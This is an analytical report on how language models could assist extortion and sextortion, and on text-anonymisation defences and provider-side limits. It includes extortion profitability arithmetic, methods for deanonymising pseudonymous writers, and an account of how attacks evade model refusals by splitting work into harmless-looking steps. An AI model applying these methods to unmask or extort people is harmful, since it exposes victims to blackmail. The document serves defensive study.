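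Australia's regulator has criticised platforms for not using software that recognises "well-known coercion scripts", according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). This suggests that many offenders still send similar messages to every victim. An LLM that reworded the script for each victim could make such software less effective, and this use may matter more than making the messages persuasive.

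### Fabricated images

Fabricated images change the crime more, because the offender no longer has to persuade anyone to send a picture. An ordinary photo from a public profile is enough. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), training material for American police, now defines sextortion to cover real, stolen and AI-generated images. IWF analysts report that offenders create fake images of young people who have shared nothing sexual.

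By Snapchat's figures, about 690 of every 1,000 teenagers approached would not send a compromising photo. An offender could use a fabricated picture to threaten them as well. Nobody has published the share of victims who pay when the picture is fake. Victims may find it easier to tell a parent about a fake picture, but may also doubt that schoolmates would believe it is fake.

Thorn found that 13% of sextortion victims had been threatened with an AI-generated nude. If about a fifth of its 1,200 respondents were victims, this is roughly 30 people, and the true share could easily be between 9% and 17%. The 13% also covers all sextortion, including threats by classmates and former partners. Since 22% of victims were blackmailed for money, the share of those cases that involved a fake could be anything from zero to more than half.

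The IWF's figures have the same problem. In 2025, 397 of the 1,894 reports to Report Remove (21%) included images that the child believed were fake. There were 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Among reports with confirmed illegal images, the number of such reports rose from 221 in all of 2025 to 268 in the first half of 2026.

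These reports record what the child believed, and they include images altered with ordinary editing software. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from growing use of the new option. Many reports may not involve extortion, because fakes are also used for bullying. The IWF confirmed 394 sextortion reports in 2025 and 221 with suspected fakes, but it doesn't say how many were both. Its analysts have seen some overlap, which could be as high as 56% of the sextortion reports.

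NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025) states that reports involving generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. This category covers every link between generative AI and child sexual exploitation. Reports of financial sextortion rose 70% over the same period, from 13,842 to 23,593, so most of the AI reports must concern something other than financial sextortion.

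The second number is the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse images, which reached 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of these images showed girls, while nearly all the sextortion reports come from boys. The count therefore mostly measures a different crime. It would also miss many extortionists' fakes, because the IWF can't find a picture online if the offender shows it only to the victim.

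### How little the offender needs to know

Offenders already personalise their threats without AI. They make collages that combine a boy's pictures with his contact list from a social media site and text accusing him of serious crimes, and boys regularly send these collages to Report Remove. The offender already has the pictures and the names of the victim's contacts, so doesn't need to discover a secret or work out whom the victim cares about.

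Sextortionists use one threat that frightens nearly everybody, whereas Carlini and colleagues expect blackmail tailored to each victim. An LLM that inferred a victim's job or home town would add little to that threat.

Deanonymisation could help an offender who does not have the victim's contact list, for example if a man sent a picture from a pseudonymous account that none of his friends or colleagues follow. The threat would not be very credible until the offender knew his name, which an AI agent might find by searching the web. No such case has been documented.

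In bulk sextortion emails, the sender claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and filmed them through the webcam, and demands payment in cryptocurrency. The video almost never exists. Since 2018, many of these emails have quoted an old password from a leaked database as apparent proof of the hack. In 2024, some began to include the recipient's home address and a photograph of their house or street, like those on online map services.

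These details suggest that the sender has studied the recipient, but a simple program can copy them from a leaked customer list into thousands of otherwise identical emails. An LLM could instead add something the recipient believes is secret, such as the name of a pseudonymous account. That would be far more convincing than an address, but it would cost more per email and would work only if the LLM had matched the secret to the right person.

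## Costs, crime figures and the argument that the threat is overstated

Naming a victim's pseudonymous account in an extortion email would pay only if the extra money covered the cost of finding the account. Some researchers doubt that AI changes this calculation much. They argue that scripts, cheap labour and leaked data already do most of what an LLM could do, and that the hard part of such crimes is collecting the money.

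### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable if the chance that the victim pays, multiplied by the amount paid, is greater than the cost of the attack. Suppose each victim who pays gives $200. If an investigator spends $100 worth of time on each target, half of the targets must pay for the attacker to break even. If an agent does the same work for $4, only one in fifty must pay.

An extortionist's profit also depends on the steps between finding a name and receiving a payment. A sceptic might illustrate this with invented rates, in which an agent identifies 25% of the accounts it tries, 10% of the people identified have a secret that could be used to extort them, and 10% of those people pay $500. The expected return is 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.10 × $500, or $1.25 per account. Searching cost Lermen and colleagues between $1 and $4 per account, so the result would range from a profit of 25 cents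 to a loss of $2.75 per account.

Researchers have measured only the identification rate. Lermen's agent named about a quarter of the job-seekers it tried on Reddit, but those people had made their identities public. Wen and Li found probable matches for only 3.4% of participants in the interviews that Anthropic published. Nobody knows how many people have a secret they would pay to protect, or how many would pay if a stranger threatened to expose it.

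The $500 is at least plausible. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 64,283 sextortion complaints by age group, with total losses of $44.2 million. The average loss was $688, including people who lost nothing. It was $115 for people under 20 and $2,433 for those aged 60 or over, so an extortionist who could choose older victims might earn much more.

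The sceptic's calculation also assumes that the attacker identifies people before looking for their secrets. Secrets on pseudonymous accounts are often public, so an attacker could read the posts first and try to identify only people who had written something compromising. Du and colleagues' system built a profile from someone's posts for $0.59. If one account in ten contained a usable secret, finding one would cost $5.90 on average, and searching for the person's name would bring the total to between $6.90 and $9.90. The expected return would be 0.25 × 0.10 × $500, or $12.50, so the attacker would make a profit on average.

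However, Du and colleagues noticed that people who share secrets tend to be harder to identify. The table shows how much the result depends on such details.

| Assumptions | Return per search | Cost per search |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's rates | $1.25 | $1–4 |
| Only 3.4% identified | $0.17 | $1–4 |
| Search costs a tenth as much | $1.25 | $0.10–0.40 |
| Attacker looks for secrets first | $12.50 | $6.90–9.90 |
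| Secrets first, but half as many identified | $6.25 | $6.90–9.90 |

The cost estimates omit the time spent negotiating, the share that money launderers take and the risk of prison, while the estimated returns omit income from further demands after a first payment. LLM prices are the most predictable part of the calculation. Carlini and colleagues found that the price of a given level of LLM performance had fallen at least ninefold in three years, so an attack that would lose money today may become profitable.

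### Why scammers filter their victims

A real attacker can choose whom to target. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how a criminal should do this. He calls a person viable if attacking them yields a profit. If a share *d* of the population is viable, each success brings a net gain of *G*, and each failure costs *C*, then attacking everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a hundred is viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

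When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the attacker can score people by visible traits, such as where they live and work, and attack only those who score above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the attacker wastes less effort but misses more viable targets. The best threshold rises with (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*.

In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time, a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure, and one person in ten is viable. The attacker does best by attacking 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. If only one person in a hundred is viable and nothing else changes, the attacker does best by attacking about 34% of the viable people. The tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. In harder cases, according to Herley, a tenfold drop can cut it a thousandfold.

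He used this to explain why so many scam emails contain an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

The same formula helps answer the sceptics. Cutting *C* to a tenth almost makes up for a tenfold drop in the share of viable people. A scammer whose correspondence costs a few cents can therefore afford to answer doubtful replies, and an extortionist can pursue people who would never have been worth an investigator's time. LLMs might also improve the scoring by inferring income and family circumstances from posts.

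But Herley points out that a rich person isn't necessarily a viable victim, because the attacker still has to get the money out of them. Attackers also face a circular problem, because they need many victims to learn what a viable victim looks like. An extortionist starting with pseudonymous accounts would have no record of past victims to learn from.

### Scripts, leaked data and the money

A later article by Herley, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, separates scalable attacks such as spam, in which doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, from all others. It counts spear phishing as non-scalable because the attacker has to learn about each target, and gives the example of finding out where someone went to school in order to answer a security question.

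By this definition, an LLM agent makes each profile cheaper but doesn't make such attacks scalable, because a thousand profiles still cost a thousand times as much as one. A program that pastes addresses from a leaked list into a standard threat is cheaper still, and there are plenty of lists. According to *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), Genesis Market, a criminal site that police seized in 2023, had traded about 1.5 million stolen digital identities. But these lists seldom reveal who owns a pseudonymous account unless they come from the forum's own user records, in which case an attacker doesn't need an LLM to identify the owner.

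Labour is cheap too. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost scam operations less than commercial models did, and the sextortionists the FBI has traced to Nigeria already manage with shared scripts. Replacing these workers with an LLM makes sense only if it costs less or gets more money out of each victim.

Criminals also have to collect the money. Herley argued that turning stolen access into cash is much harder than it looks, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves need money mules to pass the money on, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the crime more than the supply of passwords does. Banks can still block stolen money. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers and helped to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%.

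This argument fits bank fraud better than extortion. Extortion victims pay personally and may not want anybody to investigate. They can also pay in cryptocurrency, which a bank can't reverse. More than a decade ago, Herley listed ransomware as one possible way to make money from infected computers and thought it worked best against people without good backups. Dozens of criminal groups now compete in the ransomware trade. A bottleneck in one kind of crime can therefore disappear, in this case for reasons that had little to do with AI.

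Another objection is that criminals with a capable agent could use it more profitably for other crimes. Extortion complaints to the FBI in 2025 involved an average loss of about $1,400, compared with about $118,000 for investment fraud. Investment fraud also doesn't require knowing a victim's secret, and victims hand over the money willingly, expecting to get more back.

### What criminals say about AI

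If LLMs had transformed extortion, criminals would probably be discussing it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for such discussion in an archive of criminal forums held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They coded about 3,200 of these by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

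They found a lot of interest but little disruption. Most online crime already runs on ready-made scripts, so being unable to write code was hardly a barrier even before chatbots. Chatbots saved skilled coders some time but helped novices little. Sellers also advertised chatbots with no safety limits, but the apparent makers of one well-known product admitted that anybody could get the same results from ChatGPT with a known trick.

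AI mattered more in schemes that earn very little per attempt and that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, pushing worthless web pages up the search rankings, and some forms of romance scam. Even so, some romance scammers complained that potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, and that people had become warier of anything that looked automated. Extortionists could meet similar wariness if thousands of people received messages from strangers who claimed to know their secrets, because each message might be easier to dismiss.

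Hughes and colleagues then took a further sample up to July 2026. Forum users had begun to use Claude widely, but mostly for ordinary programming, and many complained that they couldn't make money from what they built. The researchers' main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

Hughes and colleagues have good evidence about people who post on open forums, but it excludes invite-only groups and criminals who talk only in private. They reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. That argument is reasonable for malware but less convincing for extortion, because someone who pastes a stranger's posts into an ordinary chatbot has no product to sell and a good reason to keep the method quiet. The study also focuses mainly on technical skill, and identifying someone from their posts takes very little of it.

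Sundriyal's team reached a compatible result in a study of Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities and sorted the communities into six stages, from technical tools to money laundering. Members often discussed generative AI in the communities where criminals teach one another, but rarely in those concerned with forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money.

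This fits the idea that AI helps least at the stages where money changes hands. However, the communities for those later stages produced only about 9% of the posts and comments, so one would expect fewer mentions of AI there anyway. All nine communities deal with fraud or hacking, and none of the six stages involves threatening a victim.

### A withdrawn estimate

Some claims on the other side have been far too strong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". The exact figure was 80.83% of recorded attacks, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

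Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the MIT Sloan paper on AI-driven ransomware. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* explains that critics couldn't tell how the authors decided AI was involved in an attack, and that the paper referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

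Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argues that companies that investigate attacks still find the same old ways in, mainly stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He concludes that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His evidence is strong against the 80% figure, but it concerns how attackers get in. The criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2025 also used Claude to read the stolen files, set the demands and draft the ransom notes, which someone investigating the break-in might never notice. So the share of attacks that involve AI is unknown.

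### Marginal risk

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare AI with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what people can already do without it. An analyst has to name the threat, describe how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, give evidence that the new technology makes it worse, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions. The paper is about models that anybody can download, but the method works for other technologies too.

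The risk that LLMs add to extortion differs from step to step. It looks largest in identification, where older methods either found almost nobody or needed a specially trained network that few criminals could have built. It is smaller in writing persuasive messages, where an LLM's main advantage is cost, and may be smaller still once an extortionist has the victim's name, secret and contacts. Existing defences are also less affected at the later steps. A bank can block a suspicious payment whether or not AI wrote the threat, but practical obscurity protected people from identification only while searching was expensive.

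The added risk is therefore mostly in identifying people, a step that today's extortionists can mostly skip because they already have their victims' names. Sceptics can fairly conclude that AI has added little to extortion as criminals now practise it. Their argument is weaker for people whom criminals have so far left alone, such as someone who wrote a frank but unsigned post about an affair. The existing risk to these people is close to zero because finding them used to cost too much, so almost any extortion of them would be additional crime.

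### Complaints and losses

The FBI's totals are the obvious place to look for a change.

| Reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion complaints | 48,223 | 86,415 | 89,129 |
| Extortion losses | $74.8 million | $143.2 million | $122.5 million |
| Ransomware complaints | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 |
| Ransomware losses | $59.6 million | $12.5 million | $32.3 million |

These figures support the sceptics' view. Extortion complaints rose by 3% in 2025 and losses fell by 14%. Complaints of all kinds rose by 17% that year, from the 859,532 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The big jump in extortion came in 2024, well before the late-2025 models that Lermen and colleagues tested.

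The FBI also labels complaints that mention AI. In 2025 it applied this label to 1,764 extortion complaints, or 2% of the total, with losses of $2.9 million, and to only 16 ransomware complaints, none of which reported a loss.

The label records what a complainant wrote, so it depends on what victims notice. Victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a fluent threat, or see how a stranger identified them from a pseudonymous account. Fabricated images are probably the easiest use of AI for victims to recognise, because victims know the pictures were never taken. The label can also overstate AI's role, since people may suspect AI where there was none.

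The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes this gap to demonstrate that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the figures would look the same if most of these frauds had used no AI.

The ransomware losses are the least reliable numbers in the table. They normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, some organisations report no loss, and the total omits attacks reported directly to the FBI's local offices. A handful of large reports could explain why the total fell by four-fifths in one year and more than doubled in the next. Researchers can get a better idea of ransoms by tracing cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers, but these don't record how the attacker chose the sum or wrote the demand. Europol's count of ransomware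 brands doesn't record this either. The title of Europol's 2026 assessment, as summarised by the European law journal eucrim, names AI, encryption and proxies together as expanding cybercrime, and nobody could work out AI's share from a count of brands.

All these sources also lag behind the technology. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, and the forum study ends in July, so none of them covers what criminals have done with the stronger models released since.

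### Data that would isolate AI's effect

More recent totals wouldn't settle the question, because platforms' features, victims' willingness to report and criminals' choice of fraud all change at the same time.

The most direct evidence would come from asking victims how the extortionist could have known who they were. Police could record whether the threat concerned a pseudonymous account, and whether a data leak, a careless post or an acquaintance could explain how the extortionist linked it to the victim. A growing number of cases with no such explanation would suggest that somebody was identifying people from their writing. The FBI's current label can't show this, because it depends on the victim mentioning AI.

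Seized phones and leaked chats could show how many victims each offender contacted, how many paid and whether the offender used a model. Comparing offenders who used one with those who didn't would be informative but not conclusive, because early adopters may already have been more capable. Following the same offenders before and after they started using a model would be better.

Bans by AI companies could provide another test. After a company bans a group of extortionists, investigators who know the group's victims could check whether the group contacts fewer people or collects less money. If it carries on at the same rate, either the model wasn't adding much or the group found a substitute, and the group's chats with the model might show which.

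## Rewriting text to hide its author

An extortionist's searches have to succeed often enough to cover their cost, so an imperfect defence can still be useful. Researchers have tried several ways of changing a text so that it can't be traced to its author.

### Masking names and places

The usual method is masking. A program looks for words in fixed categories, such as names, places, organisations, dates and email addresses, and replaces them with placeholders. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, works this way.

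Masking fails because most identifying details are ordinary words. In the invented comment about the missed tram, a masking program would hide "England" and "Brazil" but leave "gennel", the tram and the school that opened early. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If a tool hides only one of these details, the other still reveals the writer's age.

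Wen and Li compared masking with stronger methods on 143 of their invented interviews. They used only interviews that at least one of twelve attackers (models with or without web search) had already identified, so the starting accuracy is much higher than in their main test.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average accuracy of the attackers | Accuracy of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
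| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and places masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Learned redaction | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details inserted | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include weak attackers such as GPT-4.1 Mini without web search, which identified only 11% of people even from the unaltered interviews. A real attacker would pick one of the best models, and those still identified more than half of the people after any of these changes.

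Wen and Li also report that at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews. But Kimi K3 alone succeeded on 85.3%, so the combined figure should be higher unless the other eleven attackers succeeded only on interviews where Kimi K3 also did.

In learned redaction, one model read the attackers' search queries, and their reasoning where available, and marked the phrases that had revealed people's identities. Wen and Li then trained a small open-weight model to find such phrases in new interviews, and deleted whatever it selected. After training, 77% of the text it selected matched the first model's marks, up from 20% before. Learned redaction deleted about six times as much text as masking replaced.

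A model received a list of true facts about each person and replaced each one it found in the interview with a plausible false one. This stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. It failed where the model had missed another mention of the same fact. Several attackers also noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right name.

### Guess, edit, repeat

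Staab and colleagues turned the attack into a defence, which they call adversarial anonymisation. One model infers private facts about the writer from the text and identifies the words that led to each inference. Another model edits those words. The first model then repeats the process using only the edited text. The loop ends when the first model can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

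In the tram comment, the guesser might first infer Sheffield from "gennel" and the tram, and an age of about 35 from the match against Brazil. The editor changes "gennel" to "alley" and cuts Brazil. The guesser can no longer tell Sheffield from Manchester, but it can still work out the year because England have rarely lost a match so early in the morning. After another round the comment reads: "Ran down the alley and still missed my ride to work. Haven't run like that since school." This version protects the writer better but loses most of what made the comment worth reading.

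Staab's team tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the facts correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool from Microsoft had been applied. When GPT-4 ran the loop of guessing and editing, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The guesses matter, because accuracy was about ten points higher when a model edited the text five times without them.

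The loop was best at hiding the most specific facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still inferred the right country 46% of the time. Some of the remaining correct guesses rested on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone writing about lipstick was a woman, and no edit can prevent such guesses without changing what the text is about.

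Fifty people then rated 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the loop's texts 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for masked texts. Their ratings for how well the loop's texts kept their meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

### False clues and usefulness

In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) had the editor add misleading clues instead of removing the real ones. If a writer is 30, for example, the editor adds clues that they are 45, and stops as soon as the guesser gets the age wrong. On 525 synthetic conversations, this cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while Staab's method, run on the same small model, cut it to 43.2%. The rewritten texts scored 92 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 99 for Staab's method, partly because the scoring model counted the added clues as made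 up.

The 7.2% probably overstates the protection, because the attacker was Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) compared IncogniText with Staab's method using GPT-4, and IncogniText no longer came out ahead.

Yang's team also introduced its own method, RUPTA, which adds a model that checks whether the text still serves its purpose, such as whether a reader can still tell the writer's occupation. The editor deals with privacy first and restores useful details only once the guesser has failed. In tests on celebrity biographies, an attacker could identify everybody from the original text, but 52.7% of them after RUPTA, 52.9% after Staab's method and 58.1% after IncogniText. A program that sorted the biographies by occupation was right 96% of the time after RUPTA, 92% after Staab's method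 and 88% after IncogniText.

RUPTA therefore protects people about as well as Staab's method and keeps more of the information its user cares about. This suits an organisation that publishes other people's texts for a known purpose, such as job research. A forum user has no such purpose to specify and mostly wants the comment to sound like a person wrote it.

### Defending against agents that search

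These tests measured what a model could infer from the text alone. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) present AURA, a method designed to protect against agents that also search the web. They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

AURA first has a model search the web and list the details that could identify this particular person, in addition to standard ones such as age and occupation. It then runs Staab's loop to find out which phrases the loop changes to hide those details. Another model writes several sets of replacements for these phrases and leaves the rest of the interview unchanged. AURA keeps the version that leaks least or, if several are equally safe, the one of those that loses the least information.

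The table shows how many of the 53 people each attacker identified. The last column shows how much information survived, measured as the share of 4,758 pairs of facts that a model could still recover. Each pair links something about a person to something they said.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
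| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One request to a model, with minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab's loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using an open-weight model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

AURA removed about a quarter of the information and left between two and seven people identifiable. Its advantage came mostly from the list of details. A version that hid only the eight standard attributes did little better than Staab's loop against some attackers. The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to hide, which may explain why they protected people less than the minimal instructions did.

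With a sample of only 53, even a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. None of the three attacking models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so these counts are probably too low for an attacker using a newer model.

### Many posts under one name

AURA and the other rewriting methods treat each text separately, but a pseudonymous account contains many texts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit test in which a program's top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time when it had one comment and 93% of the time when it had sixteen. Writing habits too faint to notice in one rewritten post may still reveal the author when many posts are combined.

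Ma's team tested this on 250 bloggers. They gave a program 16 rewritten posts by each blogger and asked it to find 16 others by the same person. With two existing methods, which rewrite each post separately, the program ranked the right blogger among its top eight matches for 94% and 84% of people respectively. The team's own method writes several versions of each post, then picks the combination that makes a person's two sets of posts least like each other and most like those of other bloggers. It lowered the figure to 61%, still far above the 3% expected from guessing.

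Ma and colleagues warn that making a person's posts resemble other people's may increase the chance that an attacker attributes the posts to one of those people.

### Paraphrasing a writer the model knows

Rewriting has to disguise a text more thoroughly when a model can already recognise the writer. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon write two paraphrases of each text in their study, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the meaning. The table shows how often two models named the right author before and after paraphrasing, averaged over the two versions.

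| Texts | Claude Opus 5.5, original | Claude Opus 5.5, paraphrased | Gemini 4 Argon, original | Gemini 4 Argon, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Signed journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Fiction | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers on language technology | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Paraphrasing helped most with the researchers' own reviews, where style presumably revealed more about the author. It hardly protected the papers from Opus 5.5, which can often guess an author from the title and abstract. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps the topic, argument and opinions, which are clues to who wrote the text.

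Paraphrasing did little to hide writers the model knew well. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after paraphrasing. The researchers did not run this test with the stronger Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why formal guarantees don't carry over

All these results come from tests against particular attackers, and later attackers can still read a published text. Two well-known privacy guarantees do not depend on testing, but both were designed for data in tables.

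A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same identifying details as at least *k* − 1 others. A publisher can make a table 5-anonymous by, for example, replacing birth dates with decades until at least five people share each combination of details. This doesn't work well for free text, because any phrase might identify somebody and no two people write the same comments. Making five people's posts identical would mean deleting nearly everything. The guarantee is limited even in tables, because if all five people in a group have the same illness, an attacker learns that illness without knowing which record is whose.

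A random process is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This works well for statistics about thousands of people, because one person barely affects the total. When someone rewrites a single comment, that comment is all the data, so a process with a small ε must be about equally likely to produce any given rewrite whether the comment describes a commute or a divorce.

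Frikha and colleagues tried such a method with ε at 1,000 and at 2,500. At 1,000, the output lost its meaning. At 2,500, the text barely changed and the attacker still got 62.5% of the facts right. Neither setting offers a meaningful privacy guarantee, since e^1000 has 435 digits. Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces one word at a time. With ε at 10 per word, no attacker identified anybody, but none of the information survived. At 140, 59% of the information survived and the attackers identified between four and ten of the 53 people. Both results are worse than AURA's.

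Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither RUPTA nor any other method that rewrites text with language models offers a formal guarantee.

### What one person can do

Someone who writes under a pseudonym can split their posts between several accounts. Shorter histories give an attacker less to combine, and Fable 5.2 rarely identified people who had not posted in a forum before. However, a new account lacks the reputation and acquaintances that come with an old one. Splitting helps only if the accounts have little in common. The invented music teacher opened a new account but still gave herself away by mentioning her greyhounds and gluten-free baking.

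Leaving out specific details protects people more directly than rewording does. Staab's results suggest starting with the city, because it is easy to remove and knowing it greatly reduces the number of possible authors. But some posts need such details. A coeliac asking for restaurant advice, for example, has to mention both the illness and the town. Writers can change details that don't matter, such as a child's age, as long as they use the same false version in every post.

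A writer can also run Staab's loop by hand, asking a chatbot what a draft reveals and then editing it. The chatbot's provider receives the text unless the writer runs an open-weight model on their own computer. At 3.5 cents per comment and round, three rounds on a history of 1,000 comments would cost up to $105, whereas Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 to search for a person. Prices have fallen since Staab's test, for attackers as well as writers.

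Deleting old posts makes them harder for a search agent to find, and may keep them out of future training data if nobody has copied them. Desai and colleagues point out that it cannot remove what existing models have learned. Researchers and archives hold large collections of Reddit comments, which may include the deleted posts. Deletion also doesn't affect pages that other people control. The teacher can delete everything she wrote about running, but the race results and the school newsletter will still be online.

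## Limits set by AI providers, platforms and the law

Writers control only their own posts, but AI companies, the sites that host those posts, data publishers and lawmakers can also make identification or extortion harder.

### Why refusals are a weak barrier

Lermen and colleagues doubt that models could stop an attack like theirs by refusing to identify people, because each of its steps looks harmless. One request summarises somebody's comments, another turns the summary into an embedding, and a third ranks a few profiles by how well they match it. Recruiters and marketing firms send similar requests for ordinary reasons.

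Wen and Li used a model to search for the people behind interviews that Anthropic published. It found 42 of the 43 probable matches when asked directly to identify the interviewees, and 27 when asked only for published work that matched what the person had described. A provider that blocked every open request for a name would therefore have protected only about a third of these people.

Stricter refusals would also hinder efforts to protect privacy. The loop that Staab's team designed to protect writers needs a model that will guess private facts from a text, and so does anyone who wants to check a dataset before publishing it.

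Open-weight models run outside any provider's control, and in AgentDoxx the best of them did about as well as the best commercial models. An attacker using an open-weight model still needs a search engine. Every agent in AgentDoxx that could search used the same commercial search service, so such a service might be able to spot an attack even when no AI provider can, though nobody has tested this.

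### Telling a model to protect privacy

A company that offers an AI assistant can give the model standing instructions that apply to every user. Wen and Li tested an instruction not to identify anybody or help others do so. They used the same 143 interviews on which they had compared ways of editing the text. They still asked for the interviewee's name, so the models received conflicting instructions.

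The average accuracy of the 12 attackers fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, lower than after any of the edits. But results varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Interviews (of 143) where it named somebody | Share of interviews where its search results contained the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0% | 0 | 18% |
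| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 4 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 10 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 72 | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 132 | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 139 | 57% |

An attacker who chose GPT-5 Mini would still have identified 58% of the people, about as many as the best attacker identified after learned redaction. More importantly, attackers who run their own agent write its standing instructions and would leave this one out. The test therefore indicates what users could get from a company's assistant, such as Meta's Muse, but not what a criminal with direct access to a model could do.

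The models named nobody in 989 of the 1,716 runs, but in 37% of those runs the right name had appeared in their search results. One model ran eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, received eight pages that named them, and then gave an empty answer. Many assistants show users which pages they have opened, so a user could find the name that way.

In 58% of the runs without a name, the model still described the person in detail. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship, which is enough for a reader to find the person with an ordinary search. The instruction did reduce how often the right name appeared in the search results, from 76.6% of runs to 43.8%.

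### Provider rules and monitoring

AI providers prohibit more uses than their models refuse. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid compiling or profiling other people's private information without permission, as well as threats and harassment. Anthropic's policy from autumn 2025 forbids collecting private information without permission.

To enforce such rules, a provider has to notice when people break them. Lermen and colleagues suggest monitoring for attempts at deanonymisation. A provider can see all of an account's requests together, so it could flag an account used to summarise information about thousands of strangers a day, even if each request looks innocent. But a recruitment company's account might look much the same.

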